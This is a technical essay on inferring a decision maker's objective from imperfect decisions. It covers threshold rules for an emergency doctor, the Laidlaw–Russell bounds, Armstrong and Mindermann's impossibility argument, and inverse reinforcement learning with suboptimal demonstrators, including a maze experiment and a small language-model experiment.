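# Inferring the objective of an imperfect decision maker from its decisions

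## What a decision between two errors reveals

Inferring an objective from decisions means working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they choose. Economists call this revealed preference. Computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning when the choices form a sequence, each affecting the next. In every version of the problem, an observer has a record of a decision maker's choices and wants to infer the objective behind them. One can write the objective as a loss that the decision maker tries to keep small, or as a utility or reward that they try to make large.

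Inferring people's objectives from their decisions is hard because people decide badly. A doctor who sends many sick patients home may care little about missed illness, or may care a great deal and be poor at spotting it, and the list of patients sent home looks the same either way. So the observer has to assume something about how the decision maker falls short of their objective before inferring what that objective is. The simplest assumption is that they never fall short. Hardly anyone believes this of real doctors, but with it the problem can be solved completely in a few lines of algebra, and weaker assumptions are easiest to understand as departures from it.

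*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) illustrates the problem with an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The correct decision is "yes" if the patient is having a heart attack and "no" otherwise. The doctor doesn't know which is true and has only evidence $x$, the patient's medical records and test results. The doctor follows a decision rule $h$, a function that assigns a decision to every possible body of evidence. The observer has the evidence and the doctor's decision from each of a list of past cases, and knows how often patients with each body of evidence are having a heart attack.

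### Four costs, one number

Two decisions and two states of the patient make four outcomes, and the doctor may attach a cost to each. Write $C_{10}$ for the cost of treating (1) when there is no heart attack (0), and so on, with the decision first and the truth second. Here is a made-up table in arbitrary units:

| | Heart attack | No heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | $C_{11} = 4$ | $C_{10} = 2$ |
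| Do not treat | $C_{01} = 22$ | $C_{00} = 0$ |

An observer who had to recover all four entries would be in trouble, because many different tables lead to exactly the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that only one number in the table matters. Some of the cost is out of the doctor's hands: a patient who is having a heart attack costs at least 4 whatever the doctor does, and a healthy one at least 0. Set that unavoidable part aside as a constant $b$, and the average cost of following rule $h$ is

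$$(C_{10}-C_{00})\,P(\text{treat, no heart attack}) + (C_{01}-C_{11})\,P(\text{no treatment, heart attack}) + b.$$

The two brackets are the extra costs of the two errors. In the example, needless treatment costs 2 more than leaving a healthy patient alone, and a missed heart attack costs 18 more than a treated one. Now divide both by their sum, $a = 20$. This rescales the average cost without changing which rule makes it smallest, and neither does dropping $b$. What remains for the doctor to minimise is

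$$c\,P(\text{false positive}) + (1-c)\,P(\text{false negative}), \qquad c = \frac{C_{10}-C_{00}}{(C_{10}-C_{00})+(C_{01}-C_{11})}.$$

The cost parameter $c$ is therefore the cost of a false positive when the costs of the two errors add up to one. Here $c = 2/20 = 0.1$, so the doctor counts a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as a needless treatment. As long as a correct decision always costs less than a wrong one, both brackets are positive and $c$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The higher $c$ is, the more the doctor leans towards leaving patients untreated when in doubt.

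The reduction also means that an observer can learn only how bad the doctor considers one error relative to the other. Multiplying every entry of the table by a thousand leaves $c$ at 0.1, so no record of treatment decisions, however long, could show whether the doctor regards a missed heart attack as a misfortune or a catastrophe in absolute terms.

### The rule of a perfect decision maker

Let $q(x)$ be the posterior probability that "yes" is the correct decision, given all the evidence $x$. If one in five patients with the same records and test results is having a heart attack, then $q(x) = 0.2$. A doctor who treats such a patient errs with probability $1-q$, and that error carries a loss of $c$, so the expected loss is $c(1-q)$. A doctor who does not treat errs with probability $q$, and that error carries a loss of $1-c$, so the expected loss is $(1-c)q$. With $c = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$,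 the expected loss is 0.08 for treating and 0.18 for not treating, so treating is better. With the same $c$ and $q = 0.05$, the expected losses are 0.095 and 0.045, so not treating is better.

To find where the balance tips, subtract one loss from the other:

$$c(1-q) - (1-c)q = c - q.$$

The products cancel, so treating has the smaller expected loss exactly when $q$ is greater than $c$, and the two options tie when $q$ equals $c$. The rule "treat when $q(x)$ is at least $c$" therefore minimises the doctor's expected loss for every patient, and so the average loss too. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the gap between the two options' losses. For a doctor with $c = 0.1$, not treating adds only 0.01 to the expected loss at $q = 0.11$, but 0.8 at $q = 0.9$.

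All of this was known before 2021. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, tells the designer of a classifier to choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given a cost table and a probability for each class. The rule is older in medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived probability thresholds for withholding treatment, testing further and treating. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the treatment threshold when no further test is available as $1/(1 + B/H)$, where $B$ is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and $H$ is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In the example, $B$ is 18 and $H$ is 2, so the threshold is $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, which is the same quantity as $c$.

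These works all derive decisions from costs. The observer instead infers costs from decisions, which is easy when the doctor is perfect. The observer computes $q(x)$ for every patient and sorts the patients by it. The doctor treats only the patients above some point, and that point is $c$. If the untreated patients had posterior probabilities of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.09, and the treated ones 0.14, 0.30 and 0.80, then $c$ lies between 0.09 and 0.14, and any estimate in that range agrees with all six decisions. The patient at 0.80 doesn't narrow the range, because the patient at 0.14 gives a tighter upper bound.

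The observer needs $q(x)$ to calculate $c$. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the joint distribution of evidence and heart attacks, but they concede that this rarely holds in practice. If the observer estimates the distribution from past patients instead, any error will carry over to $c$. For example, if the estimates of $q(x)$ near the switch are all 0.03 too high, the inferred $c$ will also be 0.03 too high.

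### How many decisions are enough

The six patients left a gap 0.05 wide. More patients would narrow it, but only those who happen to fall inside it, so the number of decisions the observer needs depends on how common such patients are. Laidlaw and Russell make this exact. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error the observer will tolerate in $c$, and $\delta$ the chance of missing that target that the observer will accept. Let $p_c$ be a number such that a share of at least $p_c\varepsilon$ of all cases have $q$ within $\varepsilon$ above $c$, and at least the same share within $\varepsilon$ below it. Roughly, $p_c$ is the density of cases near the threshold. Then any estimate that agrees with all the observed decisions is within $\varepsilon$ of the true $c$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once the number of decisions $m$ satisfies

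$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon},$$

where the logarithm is the natural one.

The observer's estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $c$ if the sample includes at least one patient in the band just above $c$, whom the doctor treats, and one in the band just below, whom the doctor does not. A random patient falls outside the upper band with probability at most $1 - p_c\varepsilon$, so all $m$ patients fall outside it with probability at most $(1-p_c\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-m p_c \varepsilon}$, which is at most $\delta/2$ for the stated $m$. The same bound holds for the lower band, so the probability that at least one band contains no patients is at most $\delta$.

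Suppose the observer wants to estimate $c$ to within five percentage points and accepts a 5% chance of failure, so $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$. If posterior probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$ and 74 decisions are enough, since $\log(40)/0.05 \approx 73.8$. If borderline patients are five times rarer, then $p_c = 0.2$ and the observer needs 369. In the even case, cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% raises the number only from 74 to 106, while halving the tolerated error doubles it to 148.

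An observer usually cannot know $p_c$ beforehand, since it depends on where $c$ is. With a perfect doctor, though, the true $c$ always lies in the gap between the highest untreated patient and the lowest treated one, so the observer can judge the precision of the estimate from the width of that gap without knowing $p_c$.

Could a cleverer method manage with far fewer decisions? Laidlaw and Russell prove that it could not, apart from a constant factor. For any method at all there is a decision problem, with the same density $p_c$ near the threshold, in which fewer than

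$$\frac{\log(1/2\delta)}{8\,p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions leave a chance of at least $\delta$ that the estimate is off by $\varepsilon$ or more. (The bound holds for $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, $\delta$ up to 1/2 and $p_c$ up to $1/8\varepsilon$.) They construct the problem around two doctors, one with $c = 1/2 - \varepsilon$ and the other with $c = 1/2 + \varepsilon$. A thin band of patients around $q = 1/2$ has density $p_c$, and all the rest are certain cases, with $q$ equal to 0 or 1. The two doctors agree on every certain case. With so few decisions, there is a probability of at least $2\delta$ that the sample contains no one from the band, and then the two doctors' records are the same. Whatever estimate the method produces from that record, it is wrong by at least $\varepsilon$ for one of the two doctors at least half the time.

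For the numbers above, the bound rules out success with 5 decisions or fewer when $p_c = 1$, and with 28 or fewer when $p_c = 0.2$. The gap between 5 and 74 is large enough to matter to an observer planning a study. But both bounds grow in proportion to $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$, so every method depends on borderline cases.

That conclusion applies when the observer does not choose which cases the expert sees. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) lets the observer choose them, which exponentially reduces the number of decisions needed. The observer starts with a patient at $q = 0.5$. A doctor with $c = 0.1$ treats, so the next patient is at 0.25. The doctor treats again at 0.25 and 0.125 but declines at 0.0625, so after four decisions the observer knows that $c$ lies between 0.0625 and 0.125. The midpoint is certain to be within 0.032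 of the truth, whereas 74 random patients gave an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The method requires a supply of cases at every level of probability and a doctor willing to answer, and someone working from hospital records has neither.

### Why one would want $c$ itself

An observer who only wants to predict the doctor's next decision in the same hospital needs less than this. If hardly any patients have a $q$ between 0.2 and 0.6, any threshold in that range predicts the doctor's decisions almost perfectly, so the remaining uncertainty about $c$ has little effect on the predictions. Standard results on learning a threshold guarantee this predictive accuracy without any condition on $p_c$.

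Laidlaw and Russell give three reasons for wanting to know the true $c$. The doctor may move to a hospital where patients between 0.2 and 0.6 are common, and predicting the doctor's decisions there requires the true $c$. Medical guidelines recommend how to weigh one treatment error against another, and a hospital may want to check whether its doctors follow them. Finally, a doctor whose decisions serve their own objective poorly would benefit from a better decision rule, but nobody can supply one without knowing that objective.

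They also estimate $c$ separately for different groups of patients, such as those with and without insurance. Treatment rates alone don't reliably show whether a doctor applies different standards to two groups, because the groups may differ in how many patients are near the threshold. If more of the insured patients have high posterior probabilities, a doctor with a single $c$ will treat more of them. Comparing the two switch points avoids this problem but requires more data. With $p_c = 1$ in each group, the formula gives 88 decisions per group for both estimates to be within 0.05 with 95% confidence overall.

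### Clear cases, and what it means to identify an objective

An observer cannot learn $c$ from cases where the evidence settles the matter, even though the observer knows what the doctor ought to have done. A decision problem has no uncertainty if $q(x)$ is always 0 or 1. In such a problem, a perfect doctor treats everyone at $q = 1$ and no one at $q = 0$, whether $c$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so the records are identical. Laidlaw and Russell conclude that for every $\varepsilon$ below 1/4, any method and any number of decisions, there is a value of $c$ for which the method errs by $\varepsilon$ or more at least half the time.

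Their other examples are from public health and the courts. We can learn how a government weighs freedom of movement against infection from whether it quarantines a traveller who has some symptoms and no test result. Letting a traveller go after a perfectly accurate test came back negative tells us nothing about that, because nobody would quarantine that traveller. Similarly, we can learn how a court views convicting the innocent from its decisions in cases with circumstantial evidence, but not from a case with a confession and irrefutable proof.

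Uncertainty alone is also not quite enough. If every patient in a clinic has $q = 0.5$, each decision is as uncertain as possible, but the observer learns from the first patient whether $c$ is above or below one half and learns nothing more from the rest. The observer learns more from a range of cases that includes values of $q$ close to $c$ on both sides.

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, report a rough consensus that a parameter is identifiable when different values of it produce different distributions of data. A decision maker's objective is therefore *identified* if unlimited data on its decisions would leave only one possible objective, and *partially identified* if they would leave more than one but rule out others. When posterior probabilities spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, a perfect doctor's $c$ is identified. When the probabilities take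 only the values 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9, and the doctor treats at 0.3 but not at 0.02, $c$ is partially identified. It lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.3, and data on more such patients would not narrow the interval. When the probabilities take only the values 0 and 1, every $c$ remains possible.

Identification concerns what unlimited data could determine, and the formula for $m$ concerns how quickly a finite record determines it. Both depend on the assumption about the decision maker. The claim that $c$ is identified assumes that the doctor is perfect.

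### Cervical screening and the origin of the method

Laidlaw and Russell took the name and idea of "inverse decision theory" from medical statistics. They credit Kalatu Davies's 2005 doctoral thesis at Rice University and Swartz, Cox and colleagues' *Inverse decision theory* (2006). Computing the best treatment strategy requires probabilities and losses. Medical data supply the probabilities, but it is very hard to write down a loss that combines a patient's health with the money spent on it. So the statisticians started from a strategy that doctors already accepted and looked for the set of losses under which it would be optimal.

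Their application was the detection and treatment of precancerous lesions of the cervix. Under the standard of care, a woman first has a Pap smear. If it is positive, she has a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. If that is also positive, she has a biopsy, and she is treated only if the biopsy is positive. In the conference paper *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) took the accuracy of the tests from the literature and from a sample of 624 women, assumed that the standard of care was optimal, and worked backwards through the sequence to find the costs this implied.

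A biopsy adds a cost for every woman who has one, but it spares some healthy women treatment. It is worthwhile only if needless treatment is bad enough. Swartz and colleagues calculated that treating immediately after a positive colposcopy would be better than the standard of care whenever the net loss from treating a healthy woman was less than 1.4 times the added cost of a biopsy. Anyone who considers the standard optimal must therefore believe the loss is at least that large. Swartz and colleagues also found that the ratio of cost to benefit for the whole procedure had to be at least 0.0862, which is higher than earlier work had reported.

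These are bounds, and a larger sample would not have made them exact. A Pap smear and a colposcopy, each either positive or negative, sort women into at most four groups, so the posterior probability takes at most four values and the losses are only partially identified. The emergency doctor's $c$ came out as a single number because Laidlaw and Russell allowed evidence rich enough to produce every probability in between.

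The conclusions of the cervical studies also depend heavily on whether the decision maker is assumed to be perfect. In 2006 Swartz and colleagues found evidence in favour of the standard of care. *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), written by many of the same people, concluded that the standard was probably not optimal, and that a rule requiring a biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear was better. The paper describes two uses for the method. If the accepted rule is optimal, the region of losses gives information about the actual losses. If it is not, the region contains the losses that *would* have made it optimal, and one can ask whether any of them are reasonable. The algebra is the same in both uses, so choosing between them requires a view of which losses are reasonable, and that view has to come from evidence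 or judgement other than the decisions themselves.

The same puzzle arises with emergency doctors. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds doctors use in practice have typically seemed implausibly far from those the classic model recommends. One explanation they consider is that people do not maximise expected utility, so the gap would be a departure from the model's idea of rational choice. Another is that the model left out the decision maker's own values, so the gap would reflect the doctors' aims.

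Suppose an emergency doctor switches from "no" to "yes" at $q = 0.3$, in a hospital whose guidelines imply $c = 0.1$. An observer who assumes the doctor is perfect will conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack only a little over twice as bad as a needless treatment. But a doctor who accepts the guidelines and underestimates every patient's risk by a factor of three would also switch at 0.3 and leave the same record. How much can the observer still infer about $c$ when the doctor is imperfect, and what would the observer need to know about the imperfection to infer the rest?

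## A decision maker whose mistakes are unrestricted or merely small

An observer who assumes nothing about the doctor's mistakes learns nothing about $c$. The doctor who switches at $q = 0.3$ may be perfect, may underestimate risks, or may treat everyone above that point out of habit, without weighing costs, in which case $c$ could be anything between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same is true of decisions in general. They also argue that the observer cannot solve this problem by preferring simple explanations.

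### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann split the decision maker into two parts. A reward function $R$ assigns a value to every action in every situation. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, which fixes an action for every situation. The planner includes any skill, bias or confusion the decision maker has. A pair $(p, R)$ explains the decision maker's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside the problem of short records, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows all of $\pi$ and can already predict every decision.

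Even this observer can't rule out any reward function. For any $R$, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so $R$ explains the behaviour.

Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. If $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour, then $(-p, -R)$ also does, because the minus signs cancel. For example, a doctor who wants patients to live and plans perfectly makes the same decisions as a doctor who wants them to die and always chooses the worst way to achieve it. In the emergency room, the assumption that a correct decision has a lower loss than a wrong one excludes the second doctor, but it does not exclude a doctor who acts out of habit.

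When a perfect doctor's record leaves $c$ uncertain because borderline patients are rare, the observer can look for a hospital with more of them. That doesn't help here, because an unrestricted planner could behave in any way in the new hospital too.

Because of this ambiguity, any policy chosen using the inferred reward could fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Suppose that $M$ is the largest possible difference in value between the best and the worst policy under any reward function, and that it occurs under $R$. A policy that falls short of the best by $x$ under $R$ falls short by $M - x$ under $-R$, so one of the two shortfalls is at least $M/2$. Both reward functions explain the behaviour, so observing it cannot rule out the larger shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward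 signals.

### Why simplicity does not single out the true pair

Giving simple explanations more weight is usually enough to avoid results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They consider some explanations that nobody would accept as an account of what a person wants. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner always returns $\pi$. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

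Neither strange pair can be much longer than the true explanation. A program that outputs the true planner and the true reward needs only a short addition to run the planner on the reward and get $\pi$. Another short addition builds either strange pair from $\pi$. If the additions take at most $k$ bits, the strange pairs are at most $k$ bits longer than the shortest explanation. Negating both the true planner and the true reward also adds little length, since it takes only two minus signs.

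Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not pick out the true pair, even though a person's behaviour takes much more space to list than to explain. The program for a strange pair can contain the explanation by computing the true planner and reward, working out their policy, and then outputting that policy with a reward of zero.

The argument requires a reasonable programming language, meaning one in which the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a rigged language could give the true pair the code "0" and every other pair an enormously long code, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. This only slightly weakens their argument, because whoever rigged the language would already have to know the true pair.

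A difference of $k$ bits can also matter. Under the usual prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so with $k = 10$ the prior could make the true reward about 1,000 times as probable as its negative. But the bound doesn't determine which of the two is simpler, so the negative could just as well be the more probable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture, that the true pair is much longer than the strange ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. They argue that a full account of a person's biases has to include their exact sizes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a planner would have to reproduce such differences. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and within one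 person depending on the order of the questions. These disagreements show that people have no settled procedure for telling aims from mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about the length of the true pair. The negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were as short as the strange ones, a preference for simplicity couldn't distinguish between them.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Penalizing running time counts against a planner that compares the rewards of all actions, because it has to work out the person's choice once for each action. But the planner that ignores its reward works out the choice only once, so its penalty stays small. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still allows the zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still allows the planner that looks only at immediate reward. If the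 planner and reward had to be about equally complex, one could meet that requirement by using one strange pair in some situations and the other in the rest.

### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

As a remedy, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which concern the reward or the planner and which no observation of behaviour could establish. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and errors, and since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must already share some such assumptions beyond simplicity.

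They illustrate the difficulty with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other for this decision, but both lead her to call.

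An observer who could see the procedure in Alice's head might distinguish the two cases. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But the observer would already need to know which part of her brain represents her chance of winning. In practice we would watch Alice play when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we interpret such evidence using many normative assumptions we already hold.

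Armstrong and Mindermann don't see this as a reason to give up. They think there are many options between assuming that people are rational apart from random error and assuming only that the explanation is simple. Laidlaw and Russell also accept that one can't in general learn the objective of a suboptimal decision maker, so they restrict the mistakes it can make.

### A bound on the total loss

The mildest restriction seems to be that the mistakes are small. Suppose the observer knows only that the doctor's average loss is at most $\Delta$ above that of the best possible rule. This excludes the murderous doctor, whose losses are enormous by the doctor's own standards, but it may still leave $c$ largely undetermined. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any $\Delta$ up to 1, any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4 and any estimation method, there is a hospital and a doctor within $\Delta$ of optimal for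 whom the estimate of $c$ is off by at least $\varepsilon$ at least half the time, however long the record.

The proof uses the same kind of hospital as the lower bound on the number of decisions, where nearly every case is certain. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, posterior probabilities $q$ between 0.3 and 0.7 have a density of 0.01, so only 400 of 100,000 patients are in that band. The rest have $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. One doctor has $c = 0.4$ and another has $c = 0.6$, but both treat everyone with $q$ of at least 0.4.

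This rule is optimal for the doctor with $c = 0.4$. The doctor with $c = 0.6$ should not treat patients between 0.4 and 0.6, but only 200 in 100,000 patients fall in that range. Laidlaw and Russell bound the loss from treating them by $4\varepsilon\Delta = 0.004$, which is within the permitted 0.01. The two doctors follow the same rule and leave the same record, so any estimate of $c$ from that record is wrong by at least 0.1 for at least one of them.

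The true loss is smaller still. Needlessly treating a patient with posterior probability $q$ adds $c - q$ to the expected loss, so the excess is

$$\int_{0.4}^{0.6} (0.6 - q)\times 0.01\,dq = 0.0002.$$

This record rules out no value of $c$. Even for a doctor with $c$ just below 1, the rule loses only about 0.00135, so the loss is within the permitted 0.01 for every possible $c$. With enough patients, a perfect doctor's decisions in the same hospital would identify $c$.

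The lemma describes the worst-case hospital, and the observer can learn more in others. If posterior probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a doctor who switches at $t$ loses $(c-t)^2/2$ more than the best rule. For the doctor who switches at 0.3, a bound of 0.01 then puts $c$ between about 0.16 and 0.44. This observer can reject the possibility that the doctor has $c = 0.1$ and underestimates every risk threefold, because the loss would then be 0.02. So $c$ is partially identified, but the interval is wide and more patients won't narrow it. To estimate $c$ to within 0.05, the observer would need a bound of 0.00125, because mistakes near the threshold add so little to the loss.

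### Several decision makers with declared bounds

People who share an objective but make different mistakes may together reveal more about it than any one of them alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who has records of several decision makers, possibly all imperfect, and a declared bound $\Delta_k$ on how far each person $k$ falls short of the best possible performance.

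Someone picks A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, with a declared bound of 0.1 on their average loss. If B is better by $g$, they lose $g$ nine times in ten, so $0.9g$ is at most 0.1 and $g$ is at most about 0.11. If A is better by $g$, their average loss is only $0.1g$, which stays within the bound even if $g = 1$, the largest difference on a scale from 0 to 1. A could therefore be better by any amount on this scale, but B by at most about 0.11.

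For longer tasks, let $d_k$ list the share of time that person $k$ spends on each combination of situation and action, with later steps counting for less. If $r$ lists the rewards of the same combinations, person $k$ earns $r \cdot d_k$ and falls short by

$$\max_d\; r\cdot d - r \cdot d_k,$$

where $d$ ranges over everything that some policy could achieve. The *feasible reward set* contains every $r$ for which each person's shortfall is at most their declared bound. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. Without some such rule of scale, one could satisfy any bound by multiplying all rewards by a tiny number.

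Each new decision maker adds a condition, so the set of feasible objectives cannot grow. It shrinks exactly when the newcomer falls short by more than their declared bound under some objective in the set. This is certain to happen if the newcomer spends enough time on actions that nobody took before in the same situations. Suppose the others have used 10 combinations of situation and action, and the newcomer spends half their time on different ones. Under the objective that values those 10 equally and everything else at zero, the others are optimal but the newcomer falls short by $0.5/10 = 0.05$. If the newcomer's declared bound is below 0.05, the observer can discard that objective.

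Kim and colleagues assume *consistency*, meaning that under the true objective, nobody falls short by more than their declared bound. If B were better than A by 0.3, the person in the example would fall short by 0.27, so a declared bound of 0.1 would exclude the true objective, and further data could not restore it. The set of remaining objectives would not become empty and alert the observer to the error, because the flat objective, which values everything equally, satisfies every bound.

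The observer also can't rule out wrong objectives that are close to the flat one. If everyone's declared bound is at least 0.1, the observer can't exclude the objective on which B beats A by 0.1, because under that objective nobody could fall short by more than 0.1. Observing more people with equally loose bounds doesn't help.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, avoid this by assuming that one decision maker is optimal and that the observer knows which. If the optimal one chooses A, then A is at least as good as B. If a second person chooses B, and their choices are known to be at most 0.1 worse than optimal, then A is better by at most 0.1. Suboptimal decision makers add information only where they act differently from the optimal one, and they add the most where the bounds on their errors are tight.

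The same reasoning applies to the clinic whose patients had posterior probabilities of only 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9, where a perfect doctor's decisions left $c$ anywhere between 0.02 and 0.3. Suppose the three groups are equally common, and a colleague who treats only at 0.9 is known to lose at most 0.02 on average. Leaving the 0.3 group untreated loses $(0.3 - c)/3$ on average, so $c$ must be at least 0.24. The imperfect colleague's decisions therefore narrow the range left by the perfect doctor's to between 0.24 and 0.3.

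This gain requires more data. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the feasible set with extra decision makers is never easier than with the optimal one alone. When the extra decision makers choose at random, the number of observations needed can grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the least likely action they take. These results assume that the observer can ask what each decision maker would do in any situation, which hospital records do not allow.

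### When imperfect decision makers are enough

Kim and colleagues want to infer the objective without an optimal decision maker. Let $d^*$ be the best behaviour under the true objective, which the observer never sees. They measure the remaining error by the mismatch, the largest amount by which $d^*$ falls short of optimal under any feasible objective. If the mismatch is zero, $d^*$ is optimal under every feasible objective.

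The first recovery theorem applies to decision makers who behave almost like $d^*$. The mismatch is at most the distance between $d_k$ and $d^*$, summed over all combinations of situation and action, plus the declared bound $\Delta_k$. This holds because person $k$ is within $\Delta_k$ of the best under any feasible objective and, since no reward exceeds 1, $d^*$ earns at most that distance less than person $k$. The theorem also applies to several people whose average is close to $d^*$. For the person who picks A 90% of the time when always picking A is best, the distance is $0.1 + 0.1$ and the theorem guarantees a mismatch of at most 0.3, while the true mismatch is 0.11.

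The second theorem does not require anyone to behave like $d^*$. For a tolerance $\eta$, an objective is wrong if $d^*$ falls short by more than $\eta$ under it. If $d^*$ beats some person $k$ by more than $\Delta_k - \eta$ under a wrong objective, then person $k$ falls short by more than $\eta + (\Delta_k - \eta) = \Delta_k$, and the observer can discard that objective. Kim and colleagues guarantee this lead by comparing the wrong objective with a reference objective for which $d^*$ is optimal. Person $k$ must fall short by between $\Delta_k - \eta$ and $\Delta_k$ under the reference objective, and the lead of $d^*$ over person $k$ must be larger under the wrong one. If, for every wrong objective, some person and some reference objective meet these conditions, the mismatch is at most $\eta$.

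Suppose two kinds of case are equally common, and A is truly better than B by 0.4 in both. A specialist picks A in the first kind and B in the second, falling short by 0.2 on average, which is also the declared bound. Under an objective where B is better by 0.3 in the first kind and A is better by 0.5 in the second, the specialist would fall short by 0.4 on average. This exceeds the bound, so the objective is not feasible.

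This theorem requires more than that every option has been tried, although Kim and colleagues describe it as requiring only sufficient coverage. Suppose a second specialist, with the same bound, picks B in the first kind and A in the second, so that the two specialists together use every option. If B were better by 0.4 in both kinds, each specialist would still get one kind right and fall short by 0.2, so the completely reversed objective is feasible. The theorem doesn't apply, because always picking A beats neither specialist under that objective. The same problem arises with any objective that rewards only something $d^*$ never does. Under such an objective $d^*$ earns nothing and beats nobody, so the theorem can't guarantee a tolerance smaller than the shortfall of $d^*$.

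### Comparison with likelihood and ranking

The usual ways of combining several people's decisions produce a single best-fitting objective. Likelihood methods assume logit choice, in which better options are more probable, and look for the objective that makes all the records together most probable. Ranking methods look for the objective that best fits judgements of whose behaviour was better. Kim and colleagues prove that both kinds of method can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data for which their first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small mismatch.

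For the likelihood method, the proof uses one good decision maker, who nearly always picks the best option, A, and has a tight bound, and many bad ones, who always pick B and have a bound of 1. A bound of 1 restricts nothing, so the feasible set depends only on the good decision maker. The likelihood method adds up all the records, so enough bad ones outweigh the good one. If the method assigns a precision of 5 to the good decision maker and 0.5 to each bad one, then by the paper's formula 22 bad decision makers are enough to make the estimated value of B exceed that of A by at least half the scale. The proof covers methods that fix each person's precision in advance, not methods that estimate it along with the objective.

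The counterexample for ranking is less persuasive. One person always picks A, two almost always pick B and one always picks C. The ranking method is given only the comparisons showing that each of the first three did better than the last. Two of those comparisons favour B and one favours A, so the best fit puts all the reward on B. The feasible set gives the right answer because the data used to construct it include an optimal decision maker with a declared bound of zero. Adding comparisons that rank the person who picks A above the two who pick B would be enough for the ranking method to put A first.

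Kim and colleagues then compared their method with the likelihood method in a simulated maze, a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the walker elsewhere. The simulated decision makers knew the right action at some portals and otherwise walked as if the portals weren't there. Each provided 100 walks of 40 steps. The declared bound was 0.1 and the precision was 1 for all of them. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred objective, averaged over 20 random maps (lower is better).

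| Who the decision makers are | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person $k$ knows portals 1 to $k$ | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Person $k$ knows only portal $k$ | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each person knew more than the last, the twentieth was optimal. In the harder test, with the specialists, the likelihood method barely improved. But these figures describe one objective chosen from the feasible set, while the theorems bound the worst one in it. Kim and colleagues choose the objective under which the decision makers do best, on average, compared with a deliberately poor policy. That choice may explain some of the success.

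The other experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 2,000 arithmetic problems that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated decision makers knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The test was whether the trained model scored a correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time after training with one decision maker and 75.2% with all five. With the likelihood method, the average was 32.3%, which is worse than chance. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the feasible-set method was also given an example of a poor answer, with "unknown" for every tool. Real people also make mistakes that are harder to spot than the word "unknown".

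In both experiments, Kim and colleagues set the declared bounds themselves. They acknowledge that in practice an observer may not have any, and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. But an observer can check performance only if they can already tell good decisions from bad ones. A declared bound is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and an observer can't infer it from the decisions. An observer may find it easier to say what kind of mistake a doctor makes, for instance which test results the doctor never looks at, than to quantify how much harm the mistakes do.

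## A doctor who ignores evidence the observer can name

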